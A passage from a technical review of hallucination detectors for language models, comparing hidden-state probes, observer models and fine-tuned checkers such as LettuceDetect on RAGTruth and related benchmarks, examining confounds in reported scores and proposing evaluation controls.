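LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier fine-tuned on RAGTruth to mark unsupported passages, had an AUROC of 0.864 and an F1 of 0.792 on the same 2,700 responses. The best Grounding Probe ranked responses better (AUROC 0.894) but did worse at the default cut-off (F1 0.763).

The two detectors have different strengths. This table shows AUROC by task, with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer:

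| Task | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Summarisation | 0.746 | 0.838 |

A text classifier can match exact values in structured data, such as a restaurant's opening hours. Summaries reword their sources, so the classifier has less to match, and the probe has a clear advantage. Summaries are still the hardest of the three tasks for the probe, which scored as low as 0.770 on them with other observers.

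Averaging the two detectors' scores gave better results than either alone:

$$s = 0.45\,s_{\text{LettuceDetect}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

The combination raised AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820. Even with the smallest observer, its AUROC was 0.915. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight of 0.45 using the test responses, which would normally be a reason to doubt the results. With equal weights, AUROC is almost identical, but F1 drops to 0.804, so more than half of the improvement in F1 over LettuceDetect depends on the choice of weight.

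### Results for each generator

The test set has 450 responses from each of six generators. The table shows AUROC, again with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer:

| Generator | Hallucinated | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
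| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Mean of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All responses together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The last row is higher than the mean because the generators hallucinate at such different rates. Based on the rates in the table, a detector that knew only which model wrote each response, and scored the response by that model's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on all the responses together but 0.5 within any one generator. A probe could gain some of this advantage from writing style. For a developer who uses a single generator, the mean of 0.857 is therefore a better guide than the 0.894 in the last row.

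Response length is a smaller concern. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowers the probe's score from 0.894 to just 0.881.

The probe does worst on the two GPT models, which are the ones for which outsiders most need an observer. Its F1 on them is about 0.40, and averaging it with LettuceDetect raises this to between 0.56 and 0.58. These estimates are rough because only 42 of GPT-4's test responses are hallucinated.

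All six generators also contributed to the training data, so these results don't show how the probe handles an unfamiliar one. To test that, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it with each generator left out in turn. RAGTruth gave every source to all six generators, so a probe trained without GPT-4's responses, for example, would still see five other responses to each source in the test. One version of the experiment therefore kept those sources out of training too. Leaving out a generator changed AUROC by −0.003 on average, and the researchers estimated that any loss was no more than about 0.02. This is encouraging, but all six generators date from 2023 and three are versions of Llama 2, so a current model might make subtler mistakes than the ones tested.

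Without further training, the probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval. AUROC across the four observers was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue results, but it does contain summaries, so the drop on summarisation is harder to explain.

### Earlier observers

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes probing a model other than the one that generated the response, and calls this second model an observer. Rathmayr and colleagues, writing more than a year later, say they know of no earlier work that does this.

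The observers were mainly Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each read a source text followed by a continuation, and a logistic regression used the hidden state at the final full stop to classify the continuation. A GPT-4.1 model wrote both the accurate and the false continuations for news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and the false ones contained an invented detail. A third dataset, ContraTales, has short stories whose endings can contradict the opening. In one, Jack has been bald for ten years and goes to the barber either for scalp oil or for a haircut.

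The probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum. On ContraTales, it was about 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-27B. If half the endings are false, flagging every ending as false would give an F1 of 0.67, so the result with the 9B model is modest. Probes trained on one news collection lost little accuracy on the other, whereas the F1 of a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

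The news scores are probably higher than a detector would achieve in practice. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately written hallucinations can contain telltale patterns that natural ones lack. They report 0.99, while the Grounding Probe scores 0.763 on natural errors. This gap is consistent with the problem they describe, but the two tests also differ in task, response length and base rate.

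They also added the probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it began to write summaries. Pushing towards hallucination at the strongest setting gave a hallucination rate of 86%, as judged by GPT-4.1. Pushing the other way gave 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive. When the researchers ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were also repetitive. The direction may therefore partly measure whether text repeats what came before, which would help more with spotting an invented detail than a contradiction like Jack's haircut.

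Two other papers used a separate model on RAGTruth before the Grounding Probe:

- Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, measure how much a model's predictions change when random documents replace the real ones, and how late in its layers each prediction settles. The method uses no labels. They applied it to responses from other models, including GPT-4.
- Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, trained classifiers on 18 kinds of feature, mostly from an observer's internals, such as how much attention it pays to the source. With seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the best AUROCs were 0.814 to 0.837.

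Singh and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with the Grounding Probe's. They made their own test set by splitting RAGTruth's training data, and one of their features is the score of an existing hallucination detector. They also list results for each generator, but their copy of the data didn't record which model wrote each response, so the groups are artificial and can't be used to compare generators.

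Rathmayr and colleagues describe LUMINA as a method that reads the generator's own hidden states. Yet they report an AUROC of 0.857 for it on GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses, which it could score only by using a separate model. Yeh and colleagues give the same figure for Llama-2-13B on its own responses, so Rathmayr and colleagues seem to have attributed it to the wrong generators. The Grounding Probe scored 0.916 on Llama-2-13B, but it learned from 15,090 labels, while LUMINA uses none.

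O'Neill and colleagues had already tested observer probing, but Rathmayr and colleagues tested it more thoroughly, using natural errors, human labels and held-out generators.

### Do the generator's own hidden states contain anything extra?

Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train a probe on any generator's own hidden states, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost when a different model serves as the observer. Yeh and colleagues made that kind of comparison with their label-free score. On Llama-3-8B's responses to RAGTruth prompts, the score worked at least as well with Llama-2-7B as the observer as with Llama-3-8B itself.

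Observers can also work without documents. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on several models' own TriviaQA answers and tested each detector on the other models' answers. Detectors benefited somewhat from patterns specific to their own models, but the detector's size mattered more, and small detectors did worse on answers from stronger models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for long answers from five models. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B scored about the same, within 0.02, whether it was trained on that model's answers or Llama-3.1-8B's. Larger models may do better because they have learned more facts to check an answer against.

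Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked more directly for what they call privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's correctness that only its own hidden states contain. They had Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B answer factual and mathematical questions. For each model, they trained probes on hidden states from the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used those of the other two models or of an embedding model, which represents text as vectors.

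The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. Each range covers the three models. In the last column, the test includes only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| Dataset | All questions | Questions where the models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.005 to +0.017 | +0.016 to +0.032 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.010 to +0.018 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
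| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.025 |
| MATH | −0.006 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
| GSM1K (school mathematics) | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's own probe had a consistent advantage on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' results, so they may be more informative in general.

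Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage to reading a model's own hidden states. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that reads Qwen's hidden states can predict Llama's results fairly well just by predicting Qwen's. That doesn't work on the questions where the models differed. On those questions, a probe that read the model's own hidden states did better than one that read another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and the differences were statistically significant. There was no such advantage in mathematics, though the GSM1K result is less certain because each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 questions.

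The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage reflects how well each model recalls a particular fact, whereas any model that reads a mathematical problem can detect its difficulty.

The effect is real but small. The percentages reported alongside these differences imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models differed, barely better than guessing. Averaging over layers hides some of the signal. With the best layer, and with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, added as another outside source, the three original models' advantage was 0.03 to 0.08.

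Testing only on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On those questions, any sign that the outside model will succeed is also a sign that the target model failed, so information that normally helps the probe now misleads it. The test is therefore useful for finding out whether model-specific information exists, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much performance a developer loses by using an outside probe. The results on all questions give a better estimate, and they show a loss of at most about 0.02.

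Much of what these probes detect can be found in the question's wording. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns in each question, probes retained 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the three factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, because words like "savings account" don't indicate how hard the arithmetic is.

All of these probes use only the question, so they don't show whether a generator's hidden states would add more once it has written the answer. An observer could then read the answer too.

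## How much of the reported accuracy comes from the test itself?

A detector can do well on a test without recognising a single false statement if something else about the answers gives away which ones are false. This invented test has four such clues:

| Clue | Correct item | Hallucinated item | Rule that needs no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Leipzig." | "Clara Schumann was born in Dresden, where her father taught the piano." | Flag long answers |
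| Wording | "Nothing happens if you smash a mirror." | "You get seven years of bad luck." | Flag answers that deny nothing |
| Task type | A news summary | A description of a restaurant, written from a table of data | Flag every restaurant description |
| Answer in the prompt | The prompt contains "Leipzig" and the answer is "Leipzig" | The prompt contains "Leipzig" and the answer is "Dresden" | Flag answers that don't match the prompt |

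For a rule that either flags an answer or doesn't,

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of hallucinated answers flagged} - \text{share of correct answers flagged})$$

If 90% of the false answers and 20% of the correct ones are long, flagging long answers scores 0.85.

A probe can easily learn rules like these, because hidden states contain information about length, wording and topic. These clues are sometimes useful. If a model makes more mistakes in long answers, for example, length helps to find them. But a probe that relies on such a clue will fail when the material changes, and its score isn't evidence that hidden states contain information about truth.

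### A control that scores 0.98 without a language model

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,634 answers from TruthfulQA and about 500 from each of the other datasets. They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (a medical dataset) and a set of legal questions as supplied-answer tests, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated.

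Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control measures how many words a hallucinated answer shares with the reference answer, without using a language model. It has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that a detector that scores about the same may only be picking up differences in wording.

They also built a probe of their own, called DRIFT (unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of that name):

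1. Take the hidden states from four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and average each layer over the answer's tokens.
2. For each of the six pairs of layers, subtract the earlier average from the later one. Add the cosine between the two and the length of their difference.
3. Join everything into one vector, which has 49,164 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, and fit a regularised logistic regression.

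The subtraction seems to add nothing. A linear probe given several concatenated layers can already compute any difference between them. A version that concatenated three of the layers averaged 0.883 on HaluBench across the twelve models, compared with 0.879 for DRIFT. On TruthfulQA, it averaged 0.718, compared with 0.669 for DRIFT.

These are AUROCs for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
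|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance across ten completions | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The most useful result, which is not in the table, is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran it again with freely generated answers. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' pilot, where a direction from supplied answers scored 0.477 on a model's own answers.

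Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the whole drop of 0.34 to the supplied answers. Some of the drop may have occurred because a model's real mistakes are probably harder to spot than false answers that ChatGPT wrote on instruction. They also don't explain how they graded the new answers. Armstrong and colleagues, who have since retitled their paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggest another cause for their own failure on TriviaQA. They derived their direction from short answers in a fixed format, but the model wrote full sentences, so the last token's hidden state may have encoded something different. They didn't test this explanation.

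Whatever the mix of causes, 0.96 is a bad estimate of how DRIFT would perform on a model's own answers. Researchers still use HaluEval to compare new detectors, as in *MultiHaluDet* (2026).

### Problems with PARALLAX

The control's score of 0.98 doesn't show that false answers can be recognized from their wording alone, because the control uses the answer key, which no detector has. Its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which gives one number for the pair and can't show which of the two is false. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead compared each answer with the reference, the correct answers would match it by definition. A fairer control would train a classifier on only the text of the answers.

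The table also conflicts with the idea that supplied answers make a test easy. SAPLMA, a supervised probe like DRIFT, scores only 0.54 on HaluEval. On the legal questions, where the control scores 0.89, nearly every method is close to chance and DRIFT scores 0.53.

Several of the paper's figures conflict with each other:

| Result | In one place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval, supplied answers | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
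| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 and 0.40 |
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Word-overlap control on HaluBench | 0.77 | About 0.50 |
| Kind of test for TruthfulQA | Supplied answers | Freely generated answers |

The conflict over HaluBench matters most because the paper's main positive result is that supervised probes reach 0.91 there. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu check this result, they subtract 0.77 from DRIFT's score, so 0.77 is probably the right figure for the control. But most of HaluBench's false answers were deliberately fabricated, so the 0.91 is better read as another score on supplied answers.

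The best method's score on HaluBench also levelled off by 20 training examples. A probe with tens of thousands of weights can learn from so few examples only if the two classes differ in a large and simple way. That difference could be whether the answers are true, or it could be the style of the fabricated answers.

The claim that methods without labels score near chance needs some qualification too. HaloScope, the semantic entropy probe and two other methods all score 0.67 on HaluBench. That is clearly above chance for 500 answers, though identical scores from four different methods are a little suspicious.

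Some of the low scores may come from how Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the methods. They describe HaloScope as measuring how badly a few main directions reconstruct a hidden state, but Du and colleagues' score is almost the opposite, because it is high when a state lies far out along those directions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a re-run with official code, so the description may be out of date. On supplied TruthfulQA answers with Llama-3.1-8B, their SAPLMA scored 0.656, while Sadeghi and Becker reached 0.960 with a linear probe on the same model and dataset. They don't explain the gap, but it suggests that a better set-up would have raised at least some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scores.

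Supplied-answer tests also put sampling methods at a disadvantage. In the version of TruthfulQA used here, each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. A method that asks the question ten more times and measures how much the answers disagree gives both items about the same score, so it can't do much better than 0.5. This might explain INSIDE's 0.50 on HaluEval, but not its 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

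### Guessing from the type of task

RAGTruth has a different problem. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined why detectors seemed to do well on it. They focused on ReDeEP, which measures how much an answer draws on the supplied documents and how much on what the model learned in training. ReDeEP's published scores were among the best for methods that use a model's internals.

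RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. Models hallucinate much more on the business descriptions, so Dubanowska and colleagues tried a detector that flags all of them and nothing else.

Their results imply the following counts for Llama-2-7B's 450 test responses, with 150 for each task. Annotators found hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The naive rule thus flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12%), which gives

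$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.544 - 0.121) = 0.712$$

The published AUROCs for the same model are 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.714 for semantic entropy probes, and 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP. On Llama-2-13B, the naive rule reaches 0.809, and the published detectors range from 0.803 to 0.824.

These scores show that the detectors could get most of their performance by using the task as a clue, but don't prove that they do. The hidden states do contain information about the task. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state perfectly separated business descriptions from the other tasks, probably because the prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data.

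The obvious remedy is to test within one task at a time, where the naive rule scores 0.5. These are Dubanowska and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

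Every detector's score in the table drops sharply, and plain logistic regression beats ReDeEP and SAPLMA on all three tasks. With 150 responses per task, each score has a sampling error of about 0.05, so their ranking is less certain than the drop. Logistic regression still seems to detect some signal within each task.

The classifiers that Dubanowska and colleagues trained themselves, apart from SAPLMA, may have higher true AUROCs than those listed. The listed values seem to come from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which discards most of the ranking that AUROC should measure. One of these classifiers uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. On the question-answering task, it caught 41 of 52 hallucinated responses and labeled 62 of 98 correct ones as correct. The average of those two shares is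 0.711, exactly its listed AUROC.

This matters more for the paper's other main finding, that detectors do no better than guessing on new material. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained the sparse-autoencoder classifier on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, it flagged every response, or all but one, in all six combinations. An AUROC calculated from those decisions has to be about 0.5, however well the classifier ranked the responses. The cut-off clearly failed, but we can't tell from these figures whether the ranking failed too.

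They also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on models' answers to SQuAD questions. Logistic regression scored 0.514, compared with 0.686 when they trained it on SQuAD, though its figures have the same problem. SAPLMA's figures do seem to come from scores, and it reached only 0.552. ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD even with settings tuned for SQuAD, so moving between datasets doesn't explain its failure there. On Dolly, a smaller dataset, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings from RAGTruth.

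So the effect of mixing tasks is well supported, while the evidence on new material is thinner than the paper's title suggests.

### More plausible falsehoods

False statements can also give themselves away by being silly. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset for SAPLMA includes "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the SAPLMA experiments, got nearly the same results, and then replaced the false statements with more plausible ones:

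1. Take a true statement and swap in every other value from the same column of the table, so that a sentence about one city's country gets every other country in turn.
2. Compute how probable the model finds each version, using perplexity. Drop the fact unless the true version is among the most probable 10%, since otherwise the model may not know it.
3. Keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 10% above that of the true one, and pick one of them at random, favouring the more probable.

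Probes trained on the original statements, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, averaged about 83% accuracy over five topics on those statements and 74% on the new ones. Accuracy fell from 79% to 58% for animals but only from 92% to 89% for cities. Training on the new statements raised the average to 77%. Implausible falsehoods therefore explain part of SAPLMA's accuracy, but much of it remains when the model assigns similar probabilities to true and false statements.

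A second experiment used text that the models wrote. Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b answered each TriviaQA question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right about half the time. They trained SAPLMA on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites behind TriviaQA, and tested it on the remaining site. Average accuracy for both models was 56% to 59%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help.

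This looks much worse than the AUROCs above 0.8 that other probes reach on TriviaQA, but the test is much stricter. On an ordinary set of questions, a probe can score well by recognising which questions are hard. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector got most of its TriviaQA performance from the question alone. When the model gets every question right half the time, difficulty can't help the probe identify wrong answers, so it has to judge the answers themselves. The low accuracy suggests that SAPLMA is bad at judging answers, but it doesn't predict how SAPLMA would do in normal use, where some questions are much harder than others. Both models are old, and a better-regularised probe might do somewhat better.

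The text of a model's own answers can still contain clues about whether they are correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline with ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes on generated answers. Automatic grading can add other clues. If a program marks an answer correct whenever it contains the reference answer, a rambling answer that names three cities has three chances to match, so a probe can gain accuracy by detecting rambling. According to the same paper, rough correctness labels create a false signal that persists in tests on other data, so testing a probe on a new dataset won't expose the problem if the same grader marked both.

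### Why does RAGTruth look unsolvable in one study and tractable in another?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for methods that read hidden states, but Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.894 on it for their Grounding Probe. The studies differ in at least three ways that could matter.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Dubanowska and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
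|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | About 400 | At most about 2,500 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | At most 500 | 450 | 2,700 |
| Who wrote them | Unclear | The probed model | Six models, none of them the observer |
| AUROC of a supervised probe | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.64 to 0.69 within a task | 0.857 within a generator |

Pooling responses from different generators and tasks is the best-supported explanation for the highest reported accuracies. Across 18 combinations of generator and task, Dubanowska and colleagues report hallucination rates from 4% for GPT-4 answering questions to 95% for Llama-2-13B describing businesses. If each combination had the same number of responses, a guess based only on the generator and the task would have an AUROC of about 0.84. The Grounding Probe could identify the task from the prompt, and perhaps the generator from the writing style.

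Averaging over groups removes only part of this advantage. The probe's average of 0.857 within a generator still mixes tasks, and its average of 0.859 within a task still mixes generators. Within a generator, Dubanowska and colleagues' naive rule averages 0.757 over the same six models. For GPT-4 the rule scores 0.776, not far below the probe's 0.811. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report results for a single generator on a single task, which would probably be lower than either average. Dubanowska and colleagues do hold both fixed and get 0.64 to 0.69, but they used one old generator and much less training data, and their AUROCs are probably too low.

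The amount of training data probably matters as well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth were unstable even with all 400 training examples. Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.733 to 0.803 when they cross-validated on 5,000 responses, and 0.879 to 0.894 when they trained on all 15,090.

However, the smaller experiment may also have had a different mix of tasks. A probe on the last token before the response scored only 0.52 in that experiment. In the full test set, 64% of business descriptions are hallucinated, compared with 35% of all responses, so guessing from the task alone would score about 0.72, and a probe at that position should be able to identify the task. The 5,000 responses may therefore have come mostly from one task. If so, the rise to 0.89 reflects pooling tasks as well as extra data. Training a Grounding Probe on 400 responses with the full mix of tasks would show how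 much the amount of data matters, but Rathmayr and colleagues report no such run.

The lowest scores could be due to which model wrote the responses. RAGTruth's human labels belong to responses that six models wrote in 2023, and Llama-3.3-70B wasn't one of them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that in this kind of test the model responds freely and the labels come afterwards, but they describe RAGTruth's labels as the original annotations. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses and the researchers kept the old labels, the labels would describe different text, and most methods would score near chance. If it read the old responses, the test was much like Rathmayr and colleagues', and the near-chance scores are surprising.

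The entry of 0.78 is also hard to explain. That method samples ten completions from Llama-3.3-70B and trains a classifier on how much their hidden states vary, so it never uses the labelled response. If 0.78 is correct, the prompt alone predicts the label fairly well, perhaps because it identifies the task. But the hidden states used by DRIFT and SAPLMA also reflect the prompt, so those methods should have been able to beat 0.47.

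Sampling error can't explain the disagreement. A detector that guesses would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56 on 500 test responses, and between 0.38 and 0.62 on 100, both well below 0.86. The test size is uncertain because Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they held out 20% of each dataset, but their confidence intervals for other datasets are narrow enough to suggest that they tested on everything, perhaps through cross-validation.

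Only one of the three explanations, pooling, has direct evidence. The other two are conjectures, though they would be easy to test. Hidden states probably do contain some information about faithfulness in RAGTruth, but 0.894 probably overstates how much of it a developer with one generator and one task could use.

### Controls for a credible test

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend defining hallucination precisely, comparing each detector with naive rules and simple linear probes, and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also suggest checking whether the detector handles negation and other logical operations, and whether it can identify which part of an answer is wrong. They think detectors with narrower targets, such as whether a model has information about a given person or place, are more promising than one detector for every kind of hallucination.

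Combining their advice with the problems above gives a list of controls:

1. Use answers that the intended generator wrote freely, and report who wrote them, who graded them and how. Have people check some of the grades, especially if a program assigned them by matching text.
2. Train a text-only classifier on the same labels, without access to the reference answers, and report the probe's gain over it. Do this for the question alone as well as for the question and answer together.
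3. Report results for each generator on each task, next to a guess based on the hallucination rates of those groups. One pooled score isn't enough.
4. Check length and topic. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) is a good example. Its probes predicted from the question whether a model knew the answer, with AUROCs of 0.890 to 0.953 on three models. Question length alone scored at most 0.58 and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60. For the largest model, matching questions by length lowered the score from 0.890 to 0.831. (The test left out questions that the models only sometimes got right, which made it easier.) The right check depends on the task, too. In RAGTruth, length scores 0.712 on answers to questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks.
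5. Check whether the subject of the question gives away the label. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, one task asked about identifiers that might or might not exist in a database. For the Qwen model, a classifier that knew only which identifier the question concerned scored 0.983. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, accuracy ranged from 62% in the easiest category of question to 20% in the hardest, and among obscure questions the probe did 2.5 percentage points worse than the best baseline without hidden states.
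6. If the answers have to be supplied, make the false ones impossible to spot by themselves. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* does this with puzzles about an ant walking on a grid. Each wrong answer is the right answer to another puzzle, so a classifier that reads only the answer scores exactly 0.500. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, and wording can't explain that difference.
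7. Shuffle the labels and train again, and also train on the vectors that enter the first layer. Both versions should score about 0.5 when the probe reads the same final token in every example. Shuffling exposes errors in the test procedure, but not clues like length, because it breaks their link with the labels too.
8. Keep all answers to the same question, or from the same source document, on one side of the split between training and test data. Choose the layer, penalty and threshold without using the test answers.
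9. Test on a second dataset without retuning, and calculate AUROC from the detector's scores. Report precision and recall at the original threshold separately, so that readers can tell a bad ranking from a bad cut-off.
10. Give confidence intervals, and include enough hallucinated answers to make them narrow. Rathmayr and colleagues had only 42 from GPT-4, and the interval for their combined detector on that model ran from 0.807 to 0.930.

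## Are fine-tuned detectors more accurate?

Fine-tuned detectors are usually more accurate than frozen probes on answers that resemble their training data. In the closest comparison on long answers, fine-tuning with LoRA raised AUROC by about 0.04 over a linear probe trained on the same labels. There is much less evidence that the advantage holds on unfamiliar material. Fine-tuning with LoRA can also make the model's own answers worse.

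### What gets fine-tuned

One approach is to adapt the model that answers the questions. The developer attaches a probe to it and also trains LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. Training adjusts them so that the hidden states suit the probe, whereas an ordinary probe has to take the hidden states as they are.

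Another approach is to train a separate model as a checker. One example is LettuceDetect, which Rathmayr and colleagues combined with their Grounding Probe. It needs only text, so it also works on answers from closed models.

Developers can also train a model to state its own confidence, an idea that goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answers would be right. Training a numerical output worked better than training the model to write its confidence as text. The numerical version is much the same as a LoRA probe.

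Fine-tuning the answering model for another purpose doesn't reliably improve a probe's detection of hallucinations. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods improved linear-probe detection on TriviaQA but worsened it on NQ-Open.

### How LettuceDetect is trained

For *LettuceDetect* (2025), Kovács and Recski started from ModernBERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Each token in such a model can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They trained it on RAGTruth:

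1. Join the documents, the question and the answer into one text of up to 4,096 tokens. The average in RAGTruth is 801.
2. Label each answer token 1 if it lies in a passage that the annotators marked as unsupported, and 0 otherwise. The loss ignores the documents and the question.
3. Train the model, with a small classifier on top, to predict these labels.
4. To check a new answer, flag every token with a probability above 0.5 and merge neighbouring flagged tokens into passages.

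These are F1 scores for whole responses on the RAGTruth test set:

| Fine-tuned checker | Parameters | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 150 million | 0.655 | 0.879 | 0.505 | 0.761 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 396 million | 0.702 | 0.885 | 0.597 | 0.792 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.682 | 0.881 | 0.591 | 0.787 |
| RAG-HAT (Llama-3-8B) | 8 billion | 0.748 | 0.916 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

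LettuceDetect-large slightly beats a fine-tuned model more than 30 times its size, though RAG-HAT beats both. GPT-4-turbo, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.634. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were hallucinated, so a stricter cut-off might have raised its score. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.529, barely above the 0.52 that flagging every response would score.

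LettuceDetect needs labelled training examples of the kind of text it will check. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic, but a language model had to write the hallucinated answers used for training.

### Frozen features and LoRA on exam questions

None of those scores compares fine-tuning with a frozen probe. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, made that comparison with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and their chat versions. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and the graded answers became training data for three detectors:

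- a small neural network that reads the last layer of the frozen model
- the same network with LoRA adapters added to the model
- a LoRA-adapted model that reads a question about whether the answer is correct and chooses between "no" and "yes"

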